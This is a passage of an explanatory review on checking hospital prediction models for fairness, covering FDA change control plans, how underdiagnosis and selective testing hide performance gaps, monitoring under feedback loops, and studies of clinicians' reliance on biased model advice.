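Care without the model is harder to judge. Records from before the launch may be years old, and wards that never used the model may treat different patients. Staff may also have lost skills or habits that the model replaced. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case of radiologists who became worse at detecting disease themselves after relying too heavily on software to read mammograms. Care after a withdrawal could therefore be worse than care before the launch, at least for a while.

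Statistical methods can help when patients with similar records received different care. Inverse probability weighting, for example, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, which makes the treated and untreated groups more alike. Fosset and colleagues warn against it when almost everyone with an alert gets the same treatment, because hardly anyone is left to compare them with.

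### When should monitoring lead to a trial?

Monitoring can show that a model's sensitivity has fallen, but not whether the model still helps patients. Nurses may stop responding to alerts even though the model is still accurate, or a drop in accuracy may do no harm because staff have learned to ignore the poor predictions. Deaths and length of stay are more direct measures of how patients fare, but without a comparison group, the hospital can't tell whether the model caused a change in them.

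Fosset and colleagues propose different responses according to what monitoring finds:

- If calibration has drifted within the agreed limits and patients' outcomes haven't changed, the hospital keeps monitoring.
- If performance has fallen in a way that could harm patients, such as weaker predictions for a vulnerable group, the hospital repairs the model and tests it in a trial. The trial measures both the model's performance and an outcome such as deaths.
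- If the model has failed badly, or the definition of the disease or its standard treatment has changed, the hospital stops using it. It restarts the model only after a trial large enough to show an effect on patients.

For the second case, they suggest a stepped-wedge trial. All wards start without the repaired model and switch to it at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare wards that have switched with wards that haven't, to separate the model's effect from other changes over the same months.

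The proposal is sensible, but few hospitals could carry it out alone. Suppose 10% of patients die without the model and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,200 in each arm, and one that randomised whole wards would usually need more. If group B makes up a fifth of patients, detecting the same effect in that group alone would require about 16,000 patients in each arm. The model might change again before the hospital had enrolled that many.

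When a trial includes too few patients from one group, Fosset and colleagues suggest combining its data with records from other hospitals that use the model. In their example, older patients make up 12% of a trial at an academic hospital and 35% of patients at two community hospitals. This approach assumes that the hospitals are similar enough to combine, and it can't help a group that is missing from all of them.

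A trial is also unnecessary for many faults. If a new laboratory code has broken one of the model's inputs, the hospital can repair the input and check the model's output. A trial is most justified when the hospital doesn't know whether patients are better off with the model and would act differently depending on the answer.

### What can a manufacturer change without new approval?

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device often needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, lets the manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts: the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop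 and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application, according to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance describes three kinds of change that may qualify. A manufacturer may retrain a model on new data to improve its performance. It may let the model accept new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or, within limits, a patient's age. It may also extend the device to a particular group within its intended population, after retraining the model on more data from that group. A manufacturer could therefore launch a device without including a group for which it had too little evidence, and add that group later.

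The device's intended use must stay the same. A change that is not in the plan, or is not made by the agreed method, will probably need a new application. The plan should also state that the manufacturer will not release an update that fails its tests. The manufacturer may repeat the tests if the failure proves unrelated to the plan.

The 2024 guidance recommends subgroup tests but doesn't require them. Its questions cover whether the data represent patients by race, ethnicity, sex, age and disease severity, including combinations of these; which high-risk groups need testing; how the manufacturer will keep a gain in sensitivity from reducing specificity too much; and whether a change could introduce unintended bias. The manufacturer proposes the groups, the number of patients and the pass mark, so how well a plan protects a small group depends on those choices and on whether the FDA accepts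 them.

One recommendation especially useful for fairness is that the manufacturer compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the pass mark allows sensitivity in group B to fall by up to 3 points, and each of five updates lowers it by 2. Every update would pass a comparison with the version before it, even though group B would lose 10 points in total. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because sensitivity would by then have fallen by 4 points.

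An update that passes the manufacturer's tests can still widen a performance gap between patient groups at one hospital. Before switching, the hospital should run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare them in its own patient groups. This requires advance notice, the right to delay the update and continued access to the old version. The 2024 guidance's questions for manufacturers include whether users will be able to decline an update, which a hospital can also ask before signing the contract.

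## Why can a model pass every check and still harm a marginalised group?

The audits and monitors described so far compare a model's risk scores with the outcomes and patient groups in a hospital's records. If doctors diagnose one group less often, or the records leave out some of its patients, the checks can show equal performance across groups while the model misses many more patients in that group. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample has the same error.

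### When a group's illness goes undiagnosed

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have a disease. Doctors diagnose all 100 cases in group A but only 60 in group B. The model flags 70 of the cases in group A. In group B, it flags 42 of the 60 diagnosed cases and 10 of the 40 undiagnosed ones. An audit counts only diagnosed cases, so it finds a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, although the true sensitivity in group B is 52%.

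A fairer model can even look worse in such an audit. The table compares two models in group B, each of which also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients.

| | Flags 10 of the 40 undiagnosed cases | Flags 28 of the 40 undiagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 52% | 70% |
| Measured sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Measured false positive rate | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 30% | 26% |

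The second model finds 18 more sick patients, but the audit counts them all as false alarms. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection to the chest X-ray study discussed earlier. When the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, an audit may find no gap in an unfair model or a gap in a fair one. They consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

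Many developers train models on labels that are wrong for some patients. Labels for sepsis models, for example, often come from laboratory results, so a patient whom nobody tested counts as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how this error can grow. A model trained on these labels underestimates risk in the group that doctors test less, and staff who rely on the low scores then test that group even less.

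Unequal testing provably creates no gap in how well a model ranks patients if the groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk for the same inputs, but it can still do harm. According to *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), when a model can't tell the groups apart from its inputs, missed diagnoses in one group make its predictions worse for everyone to the same degree. Comparing the groups then reveals no gap, even if the test labels are correct.

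If the model can tell the groups apart, the underdiagnosed group bears most of the harm. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more the models' accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

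### How unequal is testing?

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Michigan, matching the visits on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse assigns on arrival. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect bloodstream infections, in 9.5% of Black patients' visits and 10.3% of White patients' visits. They ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, more often for Black patients, in 19.3% of visits compared with 17.2% for White patients. The Michigan results were similar.

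These differences are far smaller than the one in the invented example. If the missing blood cultures would have been positive as often as the others, about 8% of Black patients' infections would go unrecorded. At the flagging rates above, a model with a measured sensitivity of 70% would then have a true sensitivity of about 66%. The real error could be larger if nurses underrate how urgent Black patients' problems are, although matching without the urgency score gave similar differences.

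Less testing doesn't always mean more missed disease. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, studied 3.7 million emergency encounters that ended in a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients were less likely than White patients to have related tests, but the researchers suggest that doctors may be overtesting White patients.

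### When the untested patients are different

Selective testing can also reverse what a model learns. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients. Some forms of the disease may leave no mark on the ECG, so a patient with a normal tracing usually gets the catheter test only if something else, such as severe symptoms, worries the doctor. These invented figures show the effect.

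| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 50 have the disease (5%) | 1,000, of whom 300 have it (30%) |
| Tested | 60, of whom 40 have it (67%) | 900, of whom 290 have it (32%) |
| Not tested | 940, of whom 10 have it (1%) | 100, of whom 10 have it (10%) |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a higher risk. An audit of tested patients would confirm this, but among untested patients a normal ECG means a lower risk.

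Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict which catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass operation. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among those patients, but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance, among untested patients. For the untested patients, the researchers used a different outcome, serious heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days. This change may explain part of the drop, since a missed case doesn't always lead to such an event and such events have other causes. But models trained only on forms of the disease that show on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients, which supports the researchers' explanation.

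The AUCs cover all patients together. If doctors refer one group for catheterisation less often, more of its patients go untested, and the model's errors will fall more heavily on that group. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere faces selective testing as well as the differences between hospitals described earlier.

Developers can try to correct the labels during training. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes estimating the labels of untested patients instead of assuming they are healthy. This may produce a better model, but the hospital still needs correct labels for some untested patients to check.

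### When a model changes the outcomes used to test it

When staff prevent the outcomes a model predicts, the model can appear less sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 patients in group A will deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 70 of them, and treatment prevents half of those 70 from deteriorating. Only 65 patients deteriorate, 35 of whom were flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 54%. In group B, the model also flags 70 of 100 such patients, but staff ignore the alerts. All 100 deteriorate, and sensitivity appears to be 70%.

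The monitor would show the model working better for group B, although it helped only group A. The 16-point gap exceeds the stop level in the invented rule from the previous section, so with enough events the hospital could restrict the model's use in group A, the only group it helps.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes, and a hospital could repeat it as part of its monitoring. If the predictions are changing outcomes, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the model.

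The most direct way to find out is to withhold the model's output from randomly chosen patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such hold-out groups, which receive standard care, but notes that they are difficult to set up for readmission and mortality models. Withholding the output may also put patients at risk once staff rely on the model. The burden is greatest for small groups. If group B has 100 events a year, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from 40% of group B's patients to observe 40 events unaffected by alerts, and the margin of error would still be about 14 points.

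A hospital could also pause the treatment instead of the model, but it would then have to find other work for the staff who deliver the treatment. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) prefer to use data from randomised trials of the treatment where they exist. The untreated half of a trial gives an unbiased estimate of the model's performance, but ignoring the treated half wastes data. Their method uses the untreated patients to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, then reweights the treated patients to resemble an untreated group. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method chose the better of two models more reliably than evaluation on untreated patients alone. The extra data would be most valuable for small groups, if the treatment's effect in those groups is known well enough.

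### Monitoring without a trial

Most hospitals have only records of ordinary care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed. The AUC for these patients would be misleading, because most of them have low scores. Calibration is more robust, since it compares predicted and observed risk among patients with the same score.

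Even calibration requires either that the choice of whom to treat depends only on the score and other recorded information, or that any error caused by unrecorded information stays constant. For example, if nurses always pick out the frailest patients by eye, the untreated patients with a 20% score may have an observed risk of 15%. A later rise to 20% would still reveal a 5-point increase. But if the hospital hires interpreters and nurses start to recognise frail patients who don't speak English, the observed risk of that group's untreated patients will fall although the model hasn't changed.

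The method also becomes less useful as staff come to trust the model. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain, and the monitor takes longer to detect a fault.

In a later paper, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used simulations to compare three things a hospital could monitor in a readmission model:

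- whether its predictive values stay above a minimum for all patients together
- whether they stay above a minimum in each group named in advance
- whether its risk scores are more extreme than the true risk in any of those groups

Each measure was tested with data from ordinary care and with data from patients randomly assigned to have a follow-up appointment or not. The third measure detected faults most reliably, especially faults that were small or affected few patients. Randomising patients sped up detection only in some scenarios. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. The results favour checking calibration within groups, though the third measure can also raise an alarm about a model that was miscalibrated from the start.

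These monitors detect a change but don't estimate the model's true sensitivity. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, offer a correction that does. In terms of numbers of patients, it is

sensitivity = 1 − (events in unflagged patients) / (observed events + prevented events).

For group A, this gives 1 − 30/(65 + 35) = 70%, the correct answer. The hospital estimates the number of prevented events by multiplying the number of extra patients it treats by the average reduction in their risk. If it treated no patients before the alerts and now treats 140 because of them, lowering their risk by 25 percentage points on average, it prevents 35 events. If it wrongly estimated the reduction at 15 points, it would count 21 prevented events and estimate a sensitivity of 65%.

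The hospital has to count treatments separately in each group. If it assumed that group B's alerts had also prevented 35 events, it would estimate B's sensitivity at 1 − 30/135, or 78%, and make the neglected group look even better served.

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones even where the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40%. But a hospital would have to estimate inputs that the simulations provided, and no test can prove that the hospital has accounted for every reason why some patients are treated and others aren't. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit sepsis or deterioration models that update their scores throughout a stay.

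### Thin records and absent patients

When patients see doctors less often, their records contain less information, so a model has fewer warning signs to work with. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 US studies, including one that tested two models for predicting whether children with asthma in Minnesota would have an attack in the next year. The study estimated each family's socioeconomic status from the value and size of its home.

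The researchers compared the balanced error rate, the average of the share of attacks the model missed and the share of children without attacks it wrongly flagged. The rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times the rate for the rest in one model and 1.25 times in the other. In the training data, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the rest. Razzano's summary describes these as missing records, but the figures cover only the entry for asthma severity.

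The study is too small to show how large the problem is. The test data included only 15 of the poorest children, eight of whom had an attack. One model flagged three of the eight, a sensitivity of 38%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 76%. The study also didn't establish that missing information caused the extra errors. It is more useful for showing that an audit by race and sex alone would not have checked for this gap.

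Hospitals can easily hide harm to a marginalised group by auditing the model only on patients with complete records. It is better to report how much information is missing in each group, and to test the model separately on patients with few earlier visits, whom any hospital can identify even if it knows nothing about their income.

People who never reach care don't appear in any of these tests. If 100 people in a community become seriously ill, 60 reach the hospital and the model flags 42 of those 60, its sensitivity is 70%, but the programme it supports can help only 42 of the 100. Similarly, if the label is readmission alone, a patient who dies at home within 30 days of discharge counts as someone who did not need help.

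Death registers and insurance claims can reveal some of these outcomes, and comparing the hospital's patients with census data can show which communities are missing. None of these sources shows how the model would have scored people whose data it never received. Insurance claims also leave out the uninsured, as the cost study did.

### Groups that the records merge or leave out

An audit can't compare groups that the hospital doesn't record. In the emergency department study, the Boston data allowed only male or female, and in Michigan only 14 of more than 541,000 visits had any other entry. Nobody could use these fields to check how a model performs for transgender or non-binary patients. The Boston hospital also listed Hispanic or Latino as a separate race, so the researchers couldn't identify Black Hispanic patients.

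Researchers sometimes merge small groups, which can hide differences between them. The asthma study combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other children into one group called "others". A hospital may also have no reliable record of patients' disability, homelessness or preferred language.

When individual information is missing, hospitals often use the patient's neighbourhood. This makes gaps look smaller, because poor people live in rich areas and rich people in poor ones. Among patients who have the outcome, let p₁ be the share who are poor in areas classed as deprived, and p₀ the share who are poor elsewhere. If the model's sensitivity depends on poverty and not on the area itself, then

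measured gap = true gap × (p₁ − p₀).

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 50% for poor patients and 75% for others, and 40% of patients in deprived areas are poor, compared with 15% elsewhere. If an audit compares deprived areas with other areas, the 25-point gap shrinks to about 6 points, and the audit would need about 16 times as many events to detect it.

The asthma researchers compared their housing measure with a national index of neighbourhood deprivation. The index was missing for 42 of the 113 children in the test data and placed only six in the most deprived quarter. None of the six had an attack, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity for them. A housing measure is more precise, but it leaves out families who have no home.

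A hospital could also use a model to guess which patients have social problems. Razzano's review includes one that predicts hunger, financial distress or unstable housing from medical records, with an AUC of 0.68. Suppose 10% of patients with the outcome have such problems. A model with this AUC would typically find about 55% of them at a threshold that wrongly selects 30% of the others. Only about 17% of the selected patients would have the problem. If the clinical model's sensitivity differed by 25 points between patients with and without social problems, the audit would show a gap of less than 3 points. Such a model may help staff decide whom to ask about housing, but it is a poor basis for an audit.

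### Checks that fail without a sign

Even when the outcomes and groups are correct, a diagnostic tool can find no problem because someone set it up wrongly. Roy and colleagues tested a tool meant to find the cause of a gap. The user names the inputs suspected of acting as proxies for group membership. The tool replaces the disadvantaged group's values for those inputs with typical values from another group and measures how much the risk scores change. It also compares the size of the model's errors inside and outside the group. If the scores change a lot, the tool attributes the gap to the model. If the errors are unusually large, it attributes the gap to wrong labels.

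The tool was correct in all 144 synthetic cases when it had the right inputs and only one possible cause at a time. When the researchers gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it never identified the model as the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, which would have sent investigators to the wrong place. When both causes were present, it named only one, the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

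A false clean result looked the same as a true one in the tool's output. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the suspect inputs before the audit, justifying them with medical knowledge and printing them beside the result. A hospital could also plant a known fault in a copy of its data and see whether the tool finds it, though this tests only the faults that someone thought to plant. The tool is weaker outside the laboratory because it compares each result with a matched set of synthetic patients with no added disparity, which hospitals don't have.

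### Evidence from outside the routine data

Chart review, in which clinicians read patients' full records, can find illness that diagnosis codes miss. In earlier work by the asthma team, diagnosis codes identified 31% of children with asthma, while a program that searched doctors' notes for asthma criteria identified 81%. Reading every chart is too expensive, but a hospital can review a sample.

In the first example in this section, the model flagged 100 patients in group B who had no diagnosis, and left 840 others without a flag or a diagnosis. Suppose clinicians review all 100 flagged patients and a random 200 of the unflagged ones. If their review is accurate, they will find 10 cases among the flagged patients and about seven among the unflagged. Seven cases in 200 imply about 29 missed cases among all 840, and the estimated sensitivity is 52%, with a plausible range of about 40% to 63%.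 These 300 reviews would be enough to show that the audit's figure of 70% was too high.

A review of patient records can find only what someone wrote down. Testing a random sample of patients, whatever their scores, would also reveal illness that nobody suspected. Random testing is reasonable when it takes a simple blood test but not when it requires a catheter in the heart, so Schubert and colleagues relied on later heart problems and deaths instead.

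Differences between doctors can sometimes substitute for testing patients at random. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to compare decision-makers who make different choices. If emergency patients see whichever doctor is free, the cases found by doctors who test more suggest how many the others miss. This fails if even the doctors who test most neglect the same group. The paper concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It uses experts' judgements to estimate what would have happened to the other patients, which records can't show, but the experts may share the assumptions behind the original decisions.

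Patients are usually the best source of information about their housing, access to food, language and disability. The model with an AUC of 0.68 was built to predict what patients had reported about themselves. Asking a sample of patients directly would let an audit group them more accurately, if the hospital asks in the languages they speak and includes those who don't answer online surveys.

Incident reports can reveal a fault that no measure was tracking, as the Michigan nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts did. The evidence that such reports work comes mostly from cases like this one, which don't show how many failures went unreported. Reports also reveal false alarms more reliably than missed patients, because staff notice an unnecessary alert but may never learn that one should have sounded. A hospital can partly correct for this by reviewing every unexpected death and emergency transfer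 to intensive care, and recording whether the model had flagged the patient and what staff did next.

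## Do fairer predictions lead to fairer care?

A risk score helps a patient only if it produces an alert, a clinician acts on the alert, and the patient gets a treatment that works. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes model fairness, which is similar performance across patient groups, from outcome fairness, which concerns gaps in health between those groups. A hospital can have one without the other, because the care that follows an alert can make up for a weak model or undo the benefit of a good one.

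### From a score to an outcome

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups will deteriorate, and a model flags 70 in each.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 70 | 70 |
| A clinician comes within an hour | 63 (90% of those flagged) | 49 (70%) |
| The patient gets the right treatment in time | 57 (90% of those seen) | 39 (80%) |
| The treatment prevents intensive care or death | 28 (50% of those treated) | 20 (50%) |

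An audit of the model would show equal sensitivity in the two groups, although eight more patients benefit in group A. A better model could hardly close this gap, because even if it flagged all 100 patients in group B, only 28 would benefit, the same number as in group A now.

CHARTwatch is an early warning system for general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. According to *From compute to care*, it collects patients' test results and vital signs every hour, assigns each patient to a risk group, and sends high-risk alerts to phones carried by the doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the ward. Care can become unequal before an alert if nurses measure some patients' vital signs less often, and after it if a doctor has to wait for an interpreter.

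RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, now sends its alerts straight to the rapid response team, the specialists who treat deteriorating patients on the wards. Mortality fell by 18%, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) adds that the team was called out more often. If ward staff used to call the team later for some groups of patients, automatic alerts should help those groups most, but an overall death rate can't show whether they did.

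### What happened to different groups under CHARTwatch

Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) examined predictions, care and outcomes by group in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*. They compared patients admitted between late 2020 and mid-2022, when the model, CHARTwatch, was in use, with patients from an earlier period, and worked out which of the earlier patients it would have flagged. They excluded admissions for COVID-19 or influenza and patients already receiving palliative care, and weighted the rest so that the two periods had a similar mix of patients. HealthManagement.org summarises their results in *equity signals from a deployed early warning model*.

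The groups were defined by age, sex, homelessness, the neighbourhood's material resources and its share of racialised or newcomer residents. The two neighbourhood measures were proxies for income and race, and had the weakness described in the previous section.

| What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Broadly similar in all groups |
| Specificity | Lower in the oldest patients, with no meaningful difference by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood |
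| Vital signs | Staff recorded them more often in all groups |
| Steroid prescriptions | Rose in several groups, including men and people from better-resourced areas |
| New code status orders | Rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients, with no significant change among others |
| Deaths without palliative care | Fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, with no significant difference within any group |
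| All deaths and transfers to intensive care | No significant change in any group |

The steroid result was a significant rise in richer areas and a non-significant rise in poorer ones. Only a direct comparison of the two rises could show whether they differed.

We can learn very little from the mortality results by group, because deaths were rare. Detecting a fall in mortality from 2.1% to 1.6% with 80% power takes about 11,400 admissions in each period. An earlier study of the same deployment, Verma and colleagues (2024), had 13,649 general medicine admissions in total, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. At those rates, a group making up 5% of these admissions would have had about seven such deaths before the launch and five after it, if the periods were equally long.

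Even the overall benefit is uncertain. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital's operator, Unity Health Toronto, announced a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths. But Verma and colleagues also followed 8,470 admissions to specialty wards without alerts, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, so something other than the model may explain part of the reduction.

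The choice of outcome matters too. Suppose the outcome is death without palliative care, and 21 of 1,000 patients (2.1%) die this way. If doctors moved five of them to palliative care before they died, the rate would fall to 1.6%, but just as many patients would die. Counting all deaths avoids this problem.

### Overdue conversations or pressure to limit treatment?

A code status order records whether staff should try to restart a patient's heart if it stops, and often whether they may use a breathing machine. Patients can choose full treatment or refuse it, so a rise in the number of orders doesn't show which they chose.

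The favourable reading is that homeless patients had been missing the conversations about goals of care that other patients were already having. They had fewer orders to begin with, and under the CHARTwatch response pathway, staff were meant to have these conversations with high-risk patients. The HealthManagement.org summary tends towards this reading and describes the change as a notable improvement.

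The worrying reading is that an alert led staff to press for limits on treatment with people who were acutely ill, often had no relative present and had reason to distrust the hospital. A doctor who thinks a homeless patient has little to go back to might present the choice differently without meaning to. The absence of a significant change in deaths or intensive care transfers is weak evidence against this, since few homeless patients would have had either. These data would help to decide between the two readings:

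| Data | Overdue conversations | Pressure to limit treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the orders | Many ask for full treatment | More refusals than among equally ill patients with homes |
| Rate of orders | Rises to the level of equally ill patients with homes | Rises above it |
| Record of the discussion | The patient could decide and had time to | Brief or missing, or held during a crisis |
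| Later care | Patients still get everything the order allows | Staff also withhold treatments the order allows |
| Patients' own accounts | They felt heard and stand by the decision | They felt pushed, or later reverse it |

The number of patients also matters. If there were only 40 in the later period, 27.5% would be 11 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 44%. That would still be a large rise, but a researcher could read all 11 orders. The period also included the pandemic, which changed hospital care for homeless people in ways unrelated to the model.

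Offering patients too few conversations about palliative care can also be unfair. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) tested a model designed to prompt palliative care consultations. Among patients who died within six months, the model missed a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, by about 5 percentage points. A hospital that used it would have offered a smaller share of those Black patients a consultation they might have wanted.

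### Do clinicians notice biased advice?

Colacci and colleagues had no data on how clinicians used the alerts, so they couldn't tell whether staff responded differently to alerts for some patient groups. Hoche and colleagues describe two ways clinicians' responses to a model can harm patients. In automation bias, clinicians rely too much on the model, which harms the patients for whom it is least accurate. In dismissal bias, they disregard it, consciously or not, which harms patients at high risk.

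*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how standard and biased AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. In the experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

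Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an X-ray with shading over the areas that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the shading fell on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations of this kind are therefore a poor safeguard against biased models.

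The wording of a model's advice may matter more. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

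According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, models tied to a specific action, such as ordering antibiotics, are more likely to improve outcomes than those that only show a score. But tying a model to an action may also let more of its bias affect care. A reasonable compromise for hospitals is to tie an alert to a step that does little harm if the model is wrong, such as examining the patient within an hour, and leave the choice of treatment open.

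More recent evidence suggests that training clinicians is not enough. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial shows that trained doctors still follow bad advice, but not whether they would notice a pattern of bias, because the errors weren't aimed at any patient group. All three experiments used written cases, whereas clinicians at the bedside have more information but less time.

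### When there are too few staff

A staff shortage can make a fair ranking unfair by changing the threshold used in practice. Suppose a readmission model flags patients with a risk score of 20% or more, and the hospital has audited it at that threshold. The nurses only have time to call some of the flagged patients, so they start with the highest scores and stop at 35%.

| Share of readmitted patients who scored | Group A | Group B |
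|---|---|---|
| 20% or more (flagged) | 60% | 60% |
| 35% or more (called) | 40% | 20% |

The audit found no gap between the groups, but among readmitted patients, those in group A were twice as likely as those in group B to have received a call. This can happen even with well-calibrated scores if group B's records contain less information, because the model then gives fewer patients in that group very high scores. The hospital should therefore repeat the audit using the lowest score that actually leads to a call as the cutoff.

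Some groups of patients also take more effort to reach. Suppose 60% of group A's patients answer a first call, but only 30% of group B's do, because more of them work shifts or share a phone. If each further call had the same 30% chance of an answer, up to three attempts would reach 66% of group B, but 80 of its patients would take about 175 calls instead of 80. A team judged on how many patients it reaches has a reason not to make the extra calls.

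Ward staff have limited attention for alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found no sign that the model worked disproportionately better or worse by age, sex, race or ethnicity, after accounting for differences in how common sepsis was. But most alerts were false, even in a simulation that silenced repeat alerts for eight hours.

Recorded sepsis was more common in men, White patients and older patients. Even when sensitivity and false positive rates are equal, a larger share of alerts is false in groups where the outcome is rarer, as shown earlier. Nurses could learn from experience to take alerts for those groups less seriously, although the sick patients in them need help just as urgently. The study didn't test whether this happens. A hospital could check by comparing how quickly nurses respond to correct alerts in each group.

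### What randomised trials report by group

Trials of clinical models have rarely reported enough to show who benefits. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found 41 trials. Half had fewer than 300 participants, and only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity. Reporting race or ethnicity doesn't by itself show whether the model helped each group.

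A system can have a large average benefit even if one group of patients gains nothing. The CONCERN trial tested an early warning system based on how nurses record their observations. According to the 2026 review, mortality was 35.6% lower and stays were 11.2% shorter. If all patients started with the same risk of death, a 39.6% fall in mortality among nine-tenths of them and no fall among the rest would produce the same overall reduction. This is worth checking because nurses may look in on some patients less often, which would give the system less evidence that those patients are getting worse.

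Testing whether a model helps one group more than another takes far more patients than testing whether it helps on average. If a group makes up a share s of a trial, the number of patients must be multiplied by roughly

1/s + 1/(1 − s)

to detect a difference between groups as large as the average effect. For a group that makes up a fifth of patients, this is about 6. For one that makes up a twentieth, it is 21. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect would find such a difference for the larger of these groups only about 20% of the time.

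A longer trial may outlast the definition of the outcome it measures. Fosset and colleagues point out that the international definition of sepsis changed in 2016, from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ damage. A trial that spanned the change would have had to switch outcomes midway or measure one that doctors no longer used. Combining several trials is more promising, if each reports results for the same groups, including those too small to analyse within a single trial.

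A shortage of places can make a trial easier to run. If a hospital has 100 places in a programme and 200 patients with similar scores, choosing by lottery is arguably fairer than taking whoever answers the phone first. The lottery also creates a comparison group at little extra cost.

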